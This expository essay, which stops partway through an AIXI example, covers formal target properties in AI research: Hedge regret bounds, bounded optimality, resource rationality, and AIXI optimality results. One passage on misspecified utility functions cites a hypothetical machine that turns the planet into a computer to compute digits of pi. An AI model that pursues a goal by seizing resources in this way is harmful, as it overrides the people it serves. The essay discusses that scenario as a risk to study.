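# Choosing a property to prove: formal targets as a way of organising AI research

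## What does it mean to start AI research from a property to be proved?

Some research in artificial intelligence (AI) begins with a mathematical statement of how a system should behave. Researchers then look for a system that satisfies the statement and prove that it does. Privacy researchers work this way when they limit how much a published statistic may reveal about any one person. So do researchers who want a classifier to give the same answer after small changes to an image, and some who want machines to accept shutdown.

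In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian describe the method in terms of "some property P". Researchers define P and hope to design systems that provably have it. Theory meets practice when the systems exhibit P in reality, which should be "something that we actually care about".

A property chosen as a research target can be tested in three ways: whether anyone can prove it of some system, whether the running system shows it, and whether it is worth having. A property can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two. People want accurate translation and can see a good program produce it, but nobody has proved that the program will. A proof about a robot may assume that its sensors never fail, so the real robot may not behave as proved. It is easy to prove and observe that a program prints its own name when it starts, but that property isn't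 useful.

Russell and Subramanian then claimed more broadly, with a little hedging, that a field's character comes from the property P its researchers choose. P determines what counts as progress and which algorithms researchers ignore. Their own candidate was bounded optimality, the property of running the best program that a given machine can run in a given class of environments.

### Terms and a running example

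A *target property* is a precisely stated condition that researchers want a system to meet and try to prove it meets. The *specification* states that condition formally, in logic, probability or another mathematical language. A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a system has the property, given stated assumptions.

The *environment* is the mathematical model of everything the system acts on and receives observations from. Russell and Subramanian define it by a set of states, a starting state, a function that gives the next state from the current state and the system's action, and a function that gives what the system observes in each state. A *policy* (they call it the agent function) is a rule that gives the system's action for every history of observations. A policy is more abstract than a program. Many programs can produce the same policy, and for some policies no program on a given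 machine is fast enough.

Suppose that someone chooses one of two weather forecasters to follow each day for 10,000 days, and learns every evening how wrong each of them was, on a scale from 0 to 1. In general, there are N options and T rounds. In each round the learner picks an option, suffers its loss, and then sees the losses of all the others. The learner doesn't know how the losses are generated. One forecaster might be good in summer and bad in winter, or an opponent who knows the learner's policy might have chosen every loss in advance.

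A small total loss cannot be the target here, because the opponent can give every option a loss of 1 every day. Researchers therefore compare. *Regret* is how much less a learner earned than the best alternative in a stated comparison class or, when counting losses, how much more it lost. The comparison class in this problem consists of the N policies that pick the same option every time:

R_T = (the learner's total loss over T rounds) − (the total loss of the best single option)

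The target property is that R_T stays small compared with T, whatever the losses are. A learner that puts all its weight on one option each round, chosen by a predictable rule, cannot have this property. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) uses this point to explain why learners randomise. With two options, the opponent can give a loss of 1 to the option the rule will pick and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner has lost T and the better option has lost at most T/2, so R_T is at least T/2.

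So the learner has to spread its weight across the options. The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997, gives option k a weight proportional to e^(−ηL_k), where L_k is the option's total loss so far, and scales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η > 0 sets how sharply the weights react to losses. The learner can use the weights as shares to split its stake among the options, or as probabilities to draw one option at random.

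The standard bound takes half a page to derive, and de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, go through it. If all losses lie between 0 and 1 and η = √(8 ln N / T), then

R_T ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For N = 2 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is about 59, or 0.006 per round. The number of forecasters has little effect because the bound depends only on its logarithm. With a thousand forecasters instead of two, the bound is 186.

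The proof uses an artificial quantity called the mix loss, which for one round is −(1/η) ln(Σ w_k e^(−ηℓ_k)), where w_k is the weight of option k and ℓ_k its loss in that round. Over T rounds the mix losses add up to −(1/η) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−ηL_k) across the options. That average is at least 1/N times its largest term, so the summed mix loss exceeds the best option's total by at most (ln N)/η. In each round, Hedge's own loss exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8. Adding the two bounds over all rounds gives R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first term is large when η is small, because Hedge moves weight away from bad options slowly, and the second is large when η is large, because single rounds change the weights too much. The η stated above minimises the sum by making the two terms equal.

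### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee has three parts: its assumptions, the property, and how strongly the property holds. For Hedge, the assumptions are that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the learner sees all of them after every round, and that it knows T beforehand. The property is regret of at most √(T ln N / 2).

Change an assumption and the number moves. A learner that does not know T can lower η as it goes along, and the bound becomes √(T ln N), as *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves. In the example that is 83 instead of 59. Or suppose that the learner sees only the loss of the option it picked, like a doctor who never learns how a patient would have done on the other drug. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats this case with an algorithm called EXP3, which runs Hedge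 on estimated losses. Its bound is √(2NT ln N), or 167. (His proof is a simple one with some slack in it. For Hedge itself it gives 118, so the missing information costs a factor of √N.)

The strength of a property is easier to overlook. If the learner uses the weights as shares, the Hedge bound holds in every run, for every sequence of losses.

If the learner draws an option at random, the same bound of 59 holds only *on average* over its draws, and an unlucky run can exceed it. Seldin considers the average and the single run equally valid targets, and analyses the average because it is "a tiny bit easier".

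Someone who will run the system only once may want a guarantee that holds *with probability at least 1−δ*, where δ is the risk of failure they accept. For losses that do not depend on the draws, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its mean, adds √(T ln(1/δ) / 2) to the bound. With δ = 0.01, this allowance for bad luck is 152, so regret stays below 211 with probability at least 99%.

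The weakest of the common guarantees holds only in the limit. Researchers call a learner "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows, and "Hannan-consistent" if this happens with probability one. An asymptotic guarantee does not constrain what the learner does in any finite time, so a learner that picks its forecaster alphabetically for the first billion days and then runs Hedge is still no-regret.

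### The Hedge bound under the three tests

The bound has been proved, and it is close to the best that anyone could prove. Seldin shows this by letting fair coin flips decide every loss. Every learner's expected loss is then T/2, while the option that turns out best in hindsight will have lost less by luck. For two options and 10,000 rounds, the gap averages about 28, so no learner can have a worst-case bound below that. With many options and many rounds, the gap approaches the bound itself, √(T ln N / 2).

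It is also easy to check whether a running system has the property, by subtracting the best option's total loss from the learner's. De Rooij and colleagues did this on artificial data, including a sequence in which two options take turns. The losses are (½, 0) in the first round, then (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and so on. Hedge's weights repeat every two rounds, so its regret can be worked out by hand. From the second round on, it loses 1/(1 + e^(−η/2)) per round, slightly more than a half. After 10,000 rounds its regret is about 30, half the bound. A programmer who left η at 1 would get a regret of about 1,225 on the same data.

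The meaning of a failed check depends on the strength of the property. If a learner that splits its stake ends with a regret of 70, then the code is wrong or some loss fell outside the range from 0 to 1. But if the learner draws at random, we can't conclude anything from one such run. No number of successful runs covers every possible sequence, so we want a proof.

The weakness of this guarantee is that low regret can be worth little. If both forecasters are completely wrong every day, the learner loses 10,000 and has a regret of zero. In the sequence where the forecasters take turns being right, the better one loses about 5,000, but anyone who noticed the pattern could have lost almost nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover that missed opportunity because "switch every day" is not in the comparison class.

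A subtler problem arises when the learner's choices affect the losses. Seldin gives an example about guarantees for predictors trained on past data. Someone predicts congestion on a network link and uses the predictions to reroute traffic, which makes the predictions invalid. Regret has a similar problem. Suppose a learner divides traffic between two links, and the delay on each is recorded. If the learner had sent all the traffic down one link, that link would have been slower, so nobody could have obtained the total calculated for the "best single option" from the recorded delays.

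Exponential weights, the rule behind Hedge, provably has small regret. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls this "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning". A large part of the theorem's value is that other people can build on it. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), for example, uses Hedge and its regret bound as a ready-made component of a longer proof. Because the theorem's assumptions are explicit, a reader can check whether they hold in the new setting.

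### Two other ways of working

Much AI research starts from a benchmark, a shared set of test cases with a score, and tries to raise the score. The advantage is that researchers measure the running system itself, without needing to understand why it works, so there can be no gap between a proof and the program. But they lack a reason to expect the same score on new cases.

Statistics can limit how far a model's true error rate is likely to exceed its measured one. If M models are compared on n test cases, the probability that any of them has a true error rate more than ε above its measured one is at most M·e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for a single model chosen beforehand, 2.2 points for the best of a thousand models, and 2.9 for the best of a million. These margins rest on two assumptions: new cases come from the same source as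 the test cases, and nobody designed a model after looking at how earlier ones scored on the same test. A public leaderboard encourages people to violate the second assumption. Seldin thinks that many popular public datasets are "heavily overfitted" for this reason, meaning that the leading models fit the quirks of the test cases. This is his expert judgement, and he offers no measurements to support it. He recommends keeping a record of every model that anyone has tried on the data, and using fresh data whenever earlier results have influenced the choice of models.

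Other researchers start from an algorithm that already works and ask afterwards what they can prove about it. In the forecasting problem, one such algorithm is follow-the-leader, which always picks the option with the smallest loss so far. Most people would do the same, and it often does well. If each option's losses are independent draws from an unchanging distribution and one option is better on average, the leader changes only finitely often and the regret stops growing. But on the sequence where the options take turns losing, the leader is always the option about to lose, and the regret is about 5,000 after 10,000 rounds.

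A researcher whose target property is small worst-case regret would reject follow-the-leader at this point. De Rooij and colleagues thought this would be a mistake, since real data are often easy. In another of their runs, the data differ from the bad sequence only at the start, and follow-the-leader finishes with a regret of ½ while the regret of Hedge, tuned for the worst case, keeps growing. So they wrote down a new target, regret within a constant factor of both follow-the-leader's regret and a good worst-case bound, and built an algorithm for it, FlipFlop, which alternates between playing like follow-the-leader and playing like Hedge. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow-the-leader plus 4.64, and its worst-case bound again grows only as √T. The constants make that worst-case bound looser than Hedge's, at about 273 against 59 for two options and 10,000 rounds. It is hard to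 say whether the property or the algorithm came first here, and researchers disagree about which should.

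## How did the definition of rationality steer AI research?

Russell and Subramanian use AI itself as their main example of a field shaped by its target property. Much of AI theory had aimed at *rationality*, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows. They compare four precise versions of that idea: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality. In their view, AI had been working towards the wrong ones, so its theory and practice had diverged.

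An example from their paper helps to separate the four. An agent has three rules for choosing an action:

| Rule | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| r2 | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| r3 | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

A rule's quality is the average reward its recommended action earns. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The agent then does whatever the best finished rule recommends, or earns nothing if no rule has finished.

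### Perfect rationality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and *expected utility* is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992), an action that leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 7 with probability 0.9 has an expected utility of 6.8. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so it doesn't have to know everything to be perfectly rational.

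Formally, let V(f, **E**) be the average utility that policy f achieves in a class of environments **E**, weighted by the probability of each environment. The perfectly rational policy is the f that maximises V(f, **E**) over all policies, including those that no machine could carry out in time.

Suppose r3 recommends the best possible action. A perfectly rational agent takes that action at time zero and earns 0.7. An agent that has to run r3 first can't act that early. Russell and Subramanian make the same point about tournament chess. A program could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but it would lose on time long before it finished. The perfectly rational policy takes the clock into account, so the searching program doesn't follow it.

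Economists have used perfect rationality to prove theorems about markets in equilibrium, and several AI projects around 1990 adopted it as the specification of an ideal agent. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's later definition of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, belongs to the same tradition. Perfect rationality defines the best behaviour, but not how to get close to it on a real computer. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says he rejected it as the aim of the field for this reason. He points out that we can't maximise utility even on a chessboard, which is tiny and fully visible and has known rules.

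### Calculative rationality

A calculatively rational program eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it started deliberating. Unlike perfect rationality, researchers can prove this property of real programs. For instance, some planning programs are calculatively rational if "rational" means finding a plan that logically guarantees the goal.

That logical meaning dominated early AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed in 1958 that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. He thought researchers should first work out what a program could do in principle and worry about speed later. Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right for the early years. Following this approach, researchers designed programs that would be correct with unlimited time, then sped them up with shortcuts and approximations.

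A calculatively rational chess program picks the right move but may take 10^50 times too long, so most of the problem was speeding it up. In the example, an agent that runs only r3 to get the best answer meets 30% of deadlines and earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. An agent that runs only r2 gets a worse answer but meets half of the deadlines, so it earns more, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian blame this target for system builders' habit of ignoring theory and working by trial and error. Even for chess, they write, theory offered little help in designing a strong program. Doyle found a related gap in the logical approach, whose only guidance to a reasoner he sums up as "If it's sound, do it!" Logic does not distinguish valid inferences that are useful from those that waste time.

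Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested in 1987 that researchers limit the complexity of the environment until a program could find the right answer quickly, which would make calculative and perfect rationality coincide. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against this. Russell and Subramanian worried instead that a program designed to be right in unlimited time may be a bad starting point for one that has to be good in limited time, though they admit this is unproven. If they are right, years of speeding up the first kind of program wouldn't lead to the second.

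### Metalevel rationality

An obvious repair is to account for the time and effort that thinking takes. The mathematician I. J. Good did this in 1971 with what he called "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after allowing for that time and effort. Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and AI, wrote in 1976 of finding the best decision after allowing for the computation needed to reach it. A metalevel rational agent chooses, for each decision, the best combination of computations and final action. In chess with a time limit for each move, it would examine exactly those positions that lead it to the best move it can find within the limit.

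Researchers with this aim built programs that reason about their own reasoning. They used *anytime algorithms*, which always have an answer ready and improve it if given more time, so the program only has to decide when to stop. Russell and Eric Wefald developed a method for estimating how much a further computation is likely to improve the decision. Russell gives the example of a chess player, who doesn't waste time planning how to win after a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. He says the method gave very good results in controlling a program's search through possible moves, though he gives no figures. It also appealed to him because "do the most valuable computation next" applies to two-player games, three-player games and games with dice, which had each needed a specially designed algorithm.

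Choosing which computation to run also takes computation. Suppose that the agent in the example needs one second to work out which rules to run. Every rule then finishes a second later, and the agent can earn at most 0.20. An agent that runs r2 without first considering which rules to run earns 0.25. In practice, the problem of how best to think is often harder than the original problem, and a third level to decide how long to spend on the second would also take time.

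Good's procedure for chess was nearly practical but far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian find it hard to see how an agent could justify such a procedure if optimality means making each decision as well as possible. But a quick, imperfect way of choosing computations makes sense in a program that will face many decisions, so they decided to judge whole programs instead.

### Bounded optimality

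A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for its machine and its class of environments. Write L_M for the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, **E**) for the value of the policy that program l produces on that machine. The two definitions then differ in what they search through:

Perfect rationality: f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**), over all policies f

Bounded optimality: l_opt = argmax_l V(l, M, **E**), over programs l in L_M

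"Argmax" means the choice that makes the value largest. The second formula accounts for time through M. While a program is still computing, its policy is to do nothing, and it loses any value that depended on acting sooner.

A best program always exists, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected tournament score. Russell and Subramanian do not say which. Russell later said that he had deliberately looked for a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. That certainty follows from counting, and does not help anyone find or recognise the program.

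Others had come close to this definition. In the 1950s, Simon called for a replacement for the all-calculating "economic man". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits him with the term "bounded rationality" for a conception of rationality suited to agents with limited knowledge and computing power. He mostly studied *satisficing*, which means searching until some option meets a preset standard. Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes many real decision-makers, but they object that Simon never let the agent's design vary, although he could calculate the best standard for certain problems. Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987. In 1991, Russell and Wefald defined it much as the 1995 paper does and, according to Furcy (1999), already proposed redefining AI as the design of boundedly optimal agents. The 1995 paper added exact definitions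 and proofs.

Game theorists had also found that the rational outcome of a game can change when players choose programs instead of individual actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players with unlimited reasoning ability play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round. Abraham Neyman showed that an essentially cooperative equilibrium can exist if each player is a simple machine with limited memory, meaning that its number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

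### What the authors could prove

To prove that an agent is bounded-optimal, a researcher has to specify the environments, the utility function and the machine, propose a method for building the program, and prove that the method yields the best program. Russell and Subramanian did this for machines that run a fixed sequence of given rules, like the agent with r1, r2 and r3. Their environments consist of separate episodes, so one decision doesn't affect the next.

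If the deadline is known, the best program is the single best rule that finishes in time. With a deadline at 6 seconds, that is r2. If there is no deadline but every second carries a penalty of c, the best program is the rule with the highest quality minus c times its running time. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, r3 is best, at 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35.

A random deadline is more interesting because a sequence of rules can then be better than one rule. In the sequence r1 r2, the first rule finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5, and the agent earns 0.2. It falls after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, and the agent earns 0.5. The value of the sequence is therefore

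0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Adding r3 at the end makes no difference, since it would finish at 14 seconds. The sequence r1 r2 and r2 alone are both worth 0.25, and no other sequence is worth more, so both are bounded-optimal. They tie because the quick answer from r1 exactly makes up for the delay to r2.

With many rules, nobody wants to try every sequence. The authors show that it's enough to consider sequences in which each rule is better than the one before, because running a worse rule after a better one only wastes time. This still leaves 2^n candidates for n rules. To search them efficiently, their algorithm uses the fact that adding a better rule to the end of a sequence raises its value by

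(new quality − old quality) × (probability that the deadline comes after the new rule finishes).

For the sequence r1 r2, this gives 0.16 for r1 plus 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for r2, which again totals 0.25. The algorithm fills in a table with the best value of any sequence that ends with a given rule at a given time, using earlier entries to calculate later ones. For 40 rules that take 1 to 40 seconds, it takes on the order of a million steps instead of checking a trillion sequences.

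They tried this on a simulated mail sorter. Letters arrive at random times. A camera reads the postcode on each one, and the machine has to send the letter to the right bin, or to a reject bin, before the next one arrives. An existing machine used a single neural network to read the codes. The researchers assumed that a network's accuracy rises quickly with its running time and then levels off, and they let their algorithm choose a sequence from 40 networks.

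The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters per minute. At that rate, the sequence was about 7% better without extra hardware. Its lead grew when arrival times became less predictable, because it had a rough answer ready if the next letter came early. This agrees with the theory, but it's weak evidence about real mail because the letters were simulated and the relation between speed and accuracy was assumed.

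The proofs also assume that someone knows the quality of every rule. In practice, a program might learn both the rules and their qualities from examples. If each learned rule is at most ε worse than the best rule with the same running time, and each quality estimate is off by at most ε_q, then the program that looks best is at most ε + 2ε_q worse than the bounded-optimal one. The quality error counts twice because the agent may overrate the sequence it picks and underrate the one it rejects. If both errors are at most 0.01, the loss is at most 0.03. The bound holds only with high probability, and only if the environment stays the same while the agent learns, a requirement the paper calls too restrictive.

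### Faster machines and unknown deadlines

Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so a theorem about one computer may be false of next year's. Computer scientists had met a similar problem when they compared algorithms, and solved it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian borrow the solution. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times faster does at least as well as any rival on the original machine. In symbols, there are k and n₀ such that for every rival program l′ and every complexity n > n₀,

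V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**),

where V* is a program's worst value over the environments of complexity n, and kM is machine M made k times faster. The program is "basically along the right lines", as they put it, and only needs better hardware. For ordinary problems where the only question is how soon a correct answer arrives, the definition reduces to the usual one for an optimal algorithm.

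With this weaker target, they could construct a *universal* program, which works whatever the deadline or cost of time. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. In the example this means doing nothing, then r1, then r1 again, then r3. A speed-up factor of four is enough. If a rival program needs t seconds, some slot in the series is at least t seconds long and less than 2t. That slot and all the shorter ones before it add up to less than 4t, so a machine four times faster finishes them within t seconds.

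On such a machine, the universal program finishes r1 after half a second and r3 after 2.75 seconds. At every possible deadline, its answer is at least as good as that of r1 r2 on the slow machine. With the deadline uniform between 0 and 10 seconds, it scores about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for r1 r2. Most of this improvement comes from the faster hardware. On the original machine, the universal program scores only 0.16, because it repeats r1 and never gets to r3 in time. Running r3 straight away on the fast machine would score 0.58. The universal program scores lower than this because it doesn't know the deadline, and the theorem limits the loss.

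The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. A signal that the deadline has come is enough. Without one, someone has to give it a standard for a good enough answer, like the preset standard in Simon's satisficing. A factor of four is modest, but the definition of asymptotic bounded optimality allows any k, so even a program that needs a machine a billion times faster can meet it. The authors say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program in a nontrivial setting "unless k were enormous", but the definition doesn't specify how large a k is too large.

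### How well the case for bounded optimality has held up

In 1997 Russell asked whether it would be interesting to claim that a system met each of the four candidate definitions of rationality, and whether the claim would sometimes be true. A claim of perfect rationality would be very interesting, but it is false outside trivial environments. A claim of calculative rationality is often true, but seldom interesting to someone who needs an answer soon. Full metalevel rationality would be interesting, but is rarely within reach. Russell thought that only bounded optimality did well on both questions, and he still preferred it when he revised the paper in 2016.

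One of the 1995 paper's three claims for bounded optimality was that people can construct provably bounded-optimal programs. The theorems establish this for short sequences of given rules, but the authors expected the strict version to be difficult for a larger space of programs. John Binder showed that even in their scheduling problem, an algorithm that can learn about the deadline distribution only by querying one probability at a time may need exponentially many queries. This effort doesn't count against the agent under the definition, because the designer does the work before the agent starts. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem about a modern chess engine or a language model.

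Another claim was that bounded optimality is desirable in reality, which Russell and Subramanian thought few people would dispute. But its desirability depends on two things the designer has to supply. One is the probability of each environment. In the example, r2 and r1 r2 tie if deadlines are spread evenly over 10 seconds. If all deadlines actually come within 4 seconds, r2 never finishes and earns nothing, while r1 r2 earns 0.1. Both programs are bounded-optimal for the assumed distribution, so the definition gives no reason to prefer r1 r2, the safer one.

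Bounded optimality is worth having only if the utility function is right. Doyle had already warned that an artificial agent's preferences can differ from its designer's, through error or because the agent changes them, and that users and bystanders have preferences of their own. By 2017 Russell regarded such a mismatch in preferences as the main risk of AI. He repeats Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that has to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and turns the whole planet into a computer to do it. A bounded-optimal program with that utility function would pursue this goal as well as its hardware allowed. Russell later replaced bounded optimality as the target with benefit to people.

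The boldest claim was that AI as a whole can be usefully described as the study of bounded optimality. Its authors said the claim might not stand the test of time, and it hasn't held up as a description of what AI researchers do. Most of them train a system and measure it on benchmarks without asking whether it is the best program for its machine.

The broader idea of a rational agent had a large effect, partly through the textbook that Russell and Peter Norvig published at the end of 1994. Russell recalls that earlier textbooks treated search, game playing and language as unrelated subjects. He and Norvig presented search, game playing and planning as special cases of rational decision-making, each suited to different assumptions about the environment. Search algorithms, for example, suit a fully visible, predictable environment with only one agent. The book also introduced readers to Markov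 decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty that operations researchers had long used but most AI researchers didn't know. Russell is describing his own book, so we should be careful about how much credit to give it. Still, it's a clear case of a definition changing what AI researchers learn. Once the aim was to maximise expected utility rather than find a guaranteed plan, statistics and economics became relevant to AI.

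### Resource rationality

Cognitive scientists have used bounded optimality for a different purpose, to explain minds that already exist. A psychologist can observe what people decide, but countless mental mechanisms could produce the same decisions. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, narrow the field by assuming that people make good use of limited brains. For a single decision, the best heuristic, or rule of thumb, is the one that maximises

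expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort,

over all the heuristics that the brain can carry out. The cost is what the person could have achieved by spending the same time and effort on something else. People don't have to solve this problem in their heads, which would bring back the trouble with metalevel rationality. Evolution and learning have already done most of the work, on this view, and left people with rules that are easy to follow.

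Some apparent mistakes then look sensible. For example, someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may take the second without looking at the rest, because all its payoffs are above $5. Simon called this satisficing, and Andrew Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that it is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which information takes effort to gather. Researchers have used the same approach to explain why shoppers react late to news about their own bank balance and why people think too much about the best and worst possible outcomes.

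The danger is that almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits. Russell himself says that one can explain people's mistakes this way "if you make enough assumptions". The procedure that Lieder and Griffiths recommend leaves some room for this, because the researcher assumes a set of mental operations and the resources each one uses, derives the best algorithm, compares its predictions with data, and revises the assumptions if the predictions are wrong. Lieder and Griffiths ask that the assumed limits rest on evidence, and they say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They treat the principle as a way to produce exact hypotheses, which can turn out false.

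In some perception experiments, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more of them are going left or right, earning points for correct answers in limited time. In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn points as fast as possible. People waited longer than was optimal, although psychologists often conclude that people decide too quickly.

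## Can a proved property turn out to be empty, unattainable or harmful?

Some researchers kept perfect rationality as an ideal and asked how a perfectly rational agent would behave in a world it had to learn about from scratch. The best-known answer is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. Theorists have since claimed or hoped that AIXI and its relatives are optimal in several senses. One of these properties turned out to hold for every possible agent, another turned out not to hold for AIXI, and a third is dangerous for an agent to have.

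### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

In each round, an agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Later rewards are discounted, so they count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each round of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9. The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν, written V(π, ν), is its expected total discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round gives a value of 1.

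AIXI doesn't know its environment, but it assumes that some computer program could simulate it. It considers every such environment and gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. If one environment's program is 10 bits shorter than another's, it starts with 1,024 times the weight. These starting weights are AIXI's *prior*. AIXI is the policy with the highest value on average across all these environments:

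AIXI = argmax_π Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

A policy can depend on everything the agent has seen, so this formula already includes learning. The best policy reweights the environments after each observation and drops those that the evidence rules out.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same sum into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored a policy by its weighted average value. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence in this sense, but notes that other agents can do better in particular environments.

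No program can compute AIXI or the score exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for an approximation that could serve as a practical test.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists the theorems that supported AIXI's reputation. Besides its top score, AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes. Hutter also proved in 2002 that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

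### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action. Pareto optimality therefore cannot rule out bad policies in this class, although it sounds like a minimum standard that would.

To see why, suppose someone claims policy B beats policy A in this sense. There must be a situation in which the two choose different actions, and we can construct an environment that leads both policies to it. If the agent takes A's action there, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it takes any other action, the reward is 0 at every step. B does worse than A in this environment, so the claim fails. The environment is computable even if A isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

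Hutter's theorem is still true, but it is a *vacuous guarantee*, meaning that every system satisfies it and so it excludes nothing. The proof that AIXI had the property passed the first of the three tests, and for 13 years nobody published a proof that every other system had it too. Anyone proposing a target can guard against this by looking for a system that lacks the property.

### Priors that make AIXI follow any policy

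AIXI's top score on the Legg–Hutter measure isn't empty, since most policies score lower. But the score depends on program length, which depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) the programs are written for. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of machine can do a lot of damage.

Choose any computable policy π, however foolish. Let ξ stand for AIXI's usual weighted mixture of environments. Now define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call a prior that puts great weight on ν *dogmatic*. They construct it as

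ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% confident that it is in ν. If it departs from π, it can expect at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. If it follows π, it can expect whatever it would have expected from π under the original mixture. So it follows π as long as that is more than 0.01.

More experience doesn't change the 99%, because ν and ξ predict the same observations while the agent follows π. The agent could discover that the threat is empty only by disobeying, and it never does because the expected loss is too large. Suppose π predicts one bit in three correctly, for a reward of 1 per correct bit. AIXI with this prior keeps earning an average of a third per bit, though it could earn a half by tossing a coin.

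An AIXI of this kind can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with the original weights. A prior can also be chosen so that a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as AIXI.

The same choice of machine matters much less when a program only has to predict a sequence, because changing it adds at most a constant number of errors. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so the evidence corrects a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it took, so it may never see the evidence that would correct its prior.

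Leike and Hutter agree that their dogmatic priors are unnatural, but researchers can't simply switch to a natural machine, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program may not rule out dogmatic priors either. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends mostly on the length of the program for π, which may be short if π is simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which reference machine to use.

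Some critics object to the weighting itself, which is based on Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects this justification for the weights.

### Is it possible to learn to act optimally everywhere?

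A property that didn't depend on the prior would avoid these problems. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two such properties in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Both concern the gap between the value of the best policy from the agent's present position and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over its lifetime goes to zero in every environment in the class. A weakly optimal agent can make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

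Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to "0 forever" and divides the rest among the possible starting rounds, with more on the early ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

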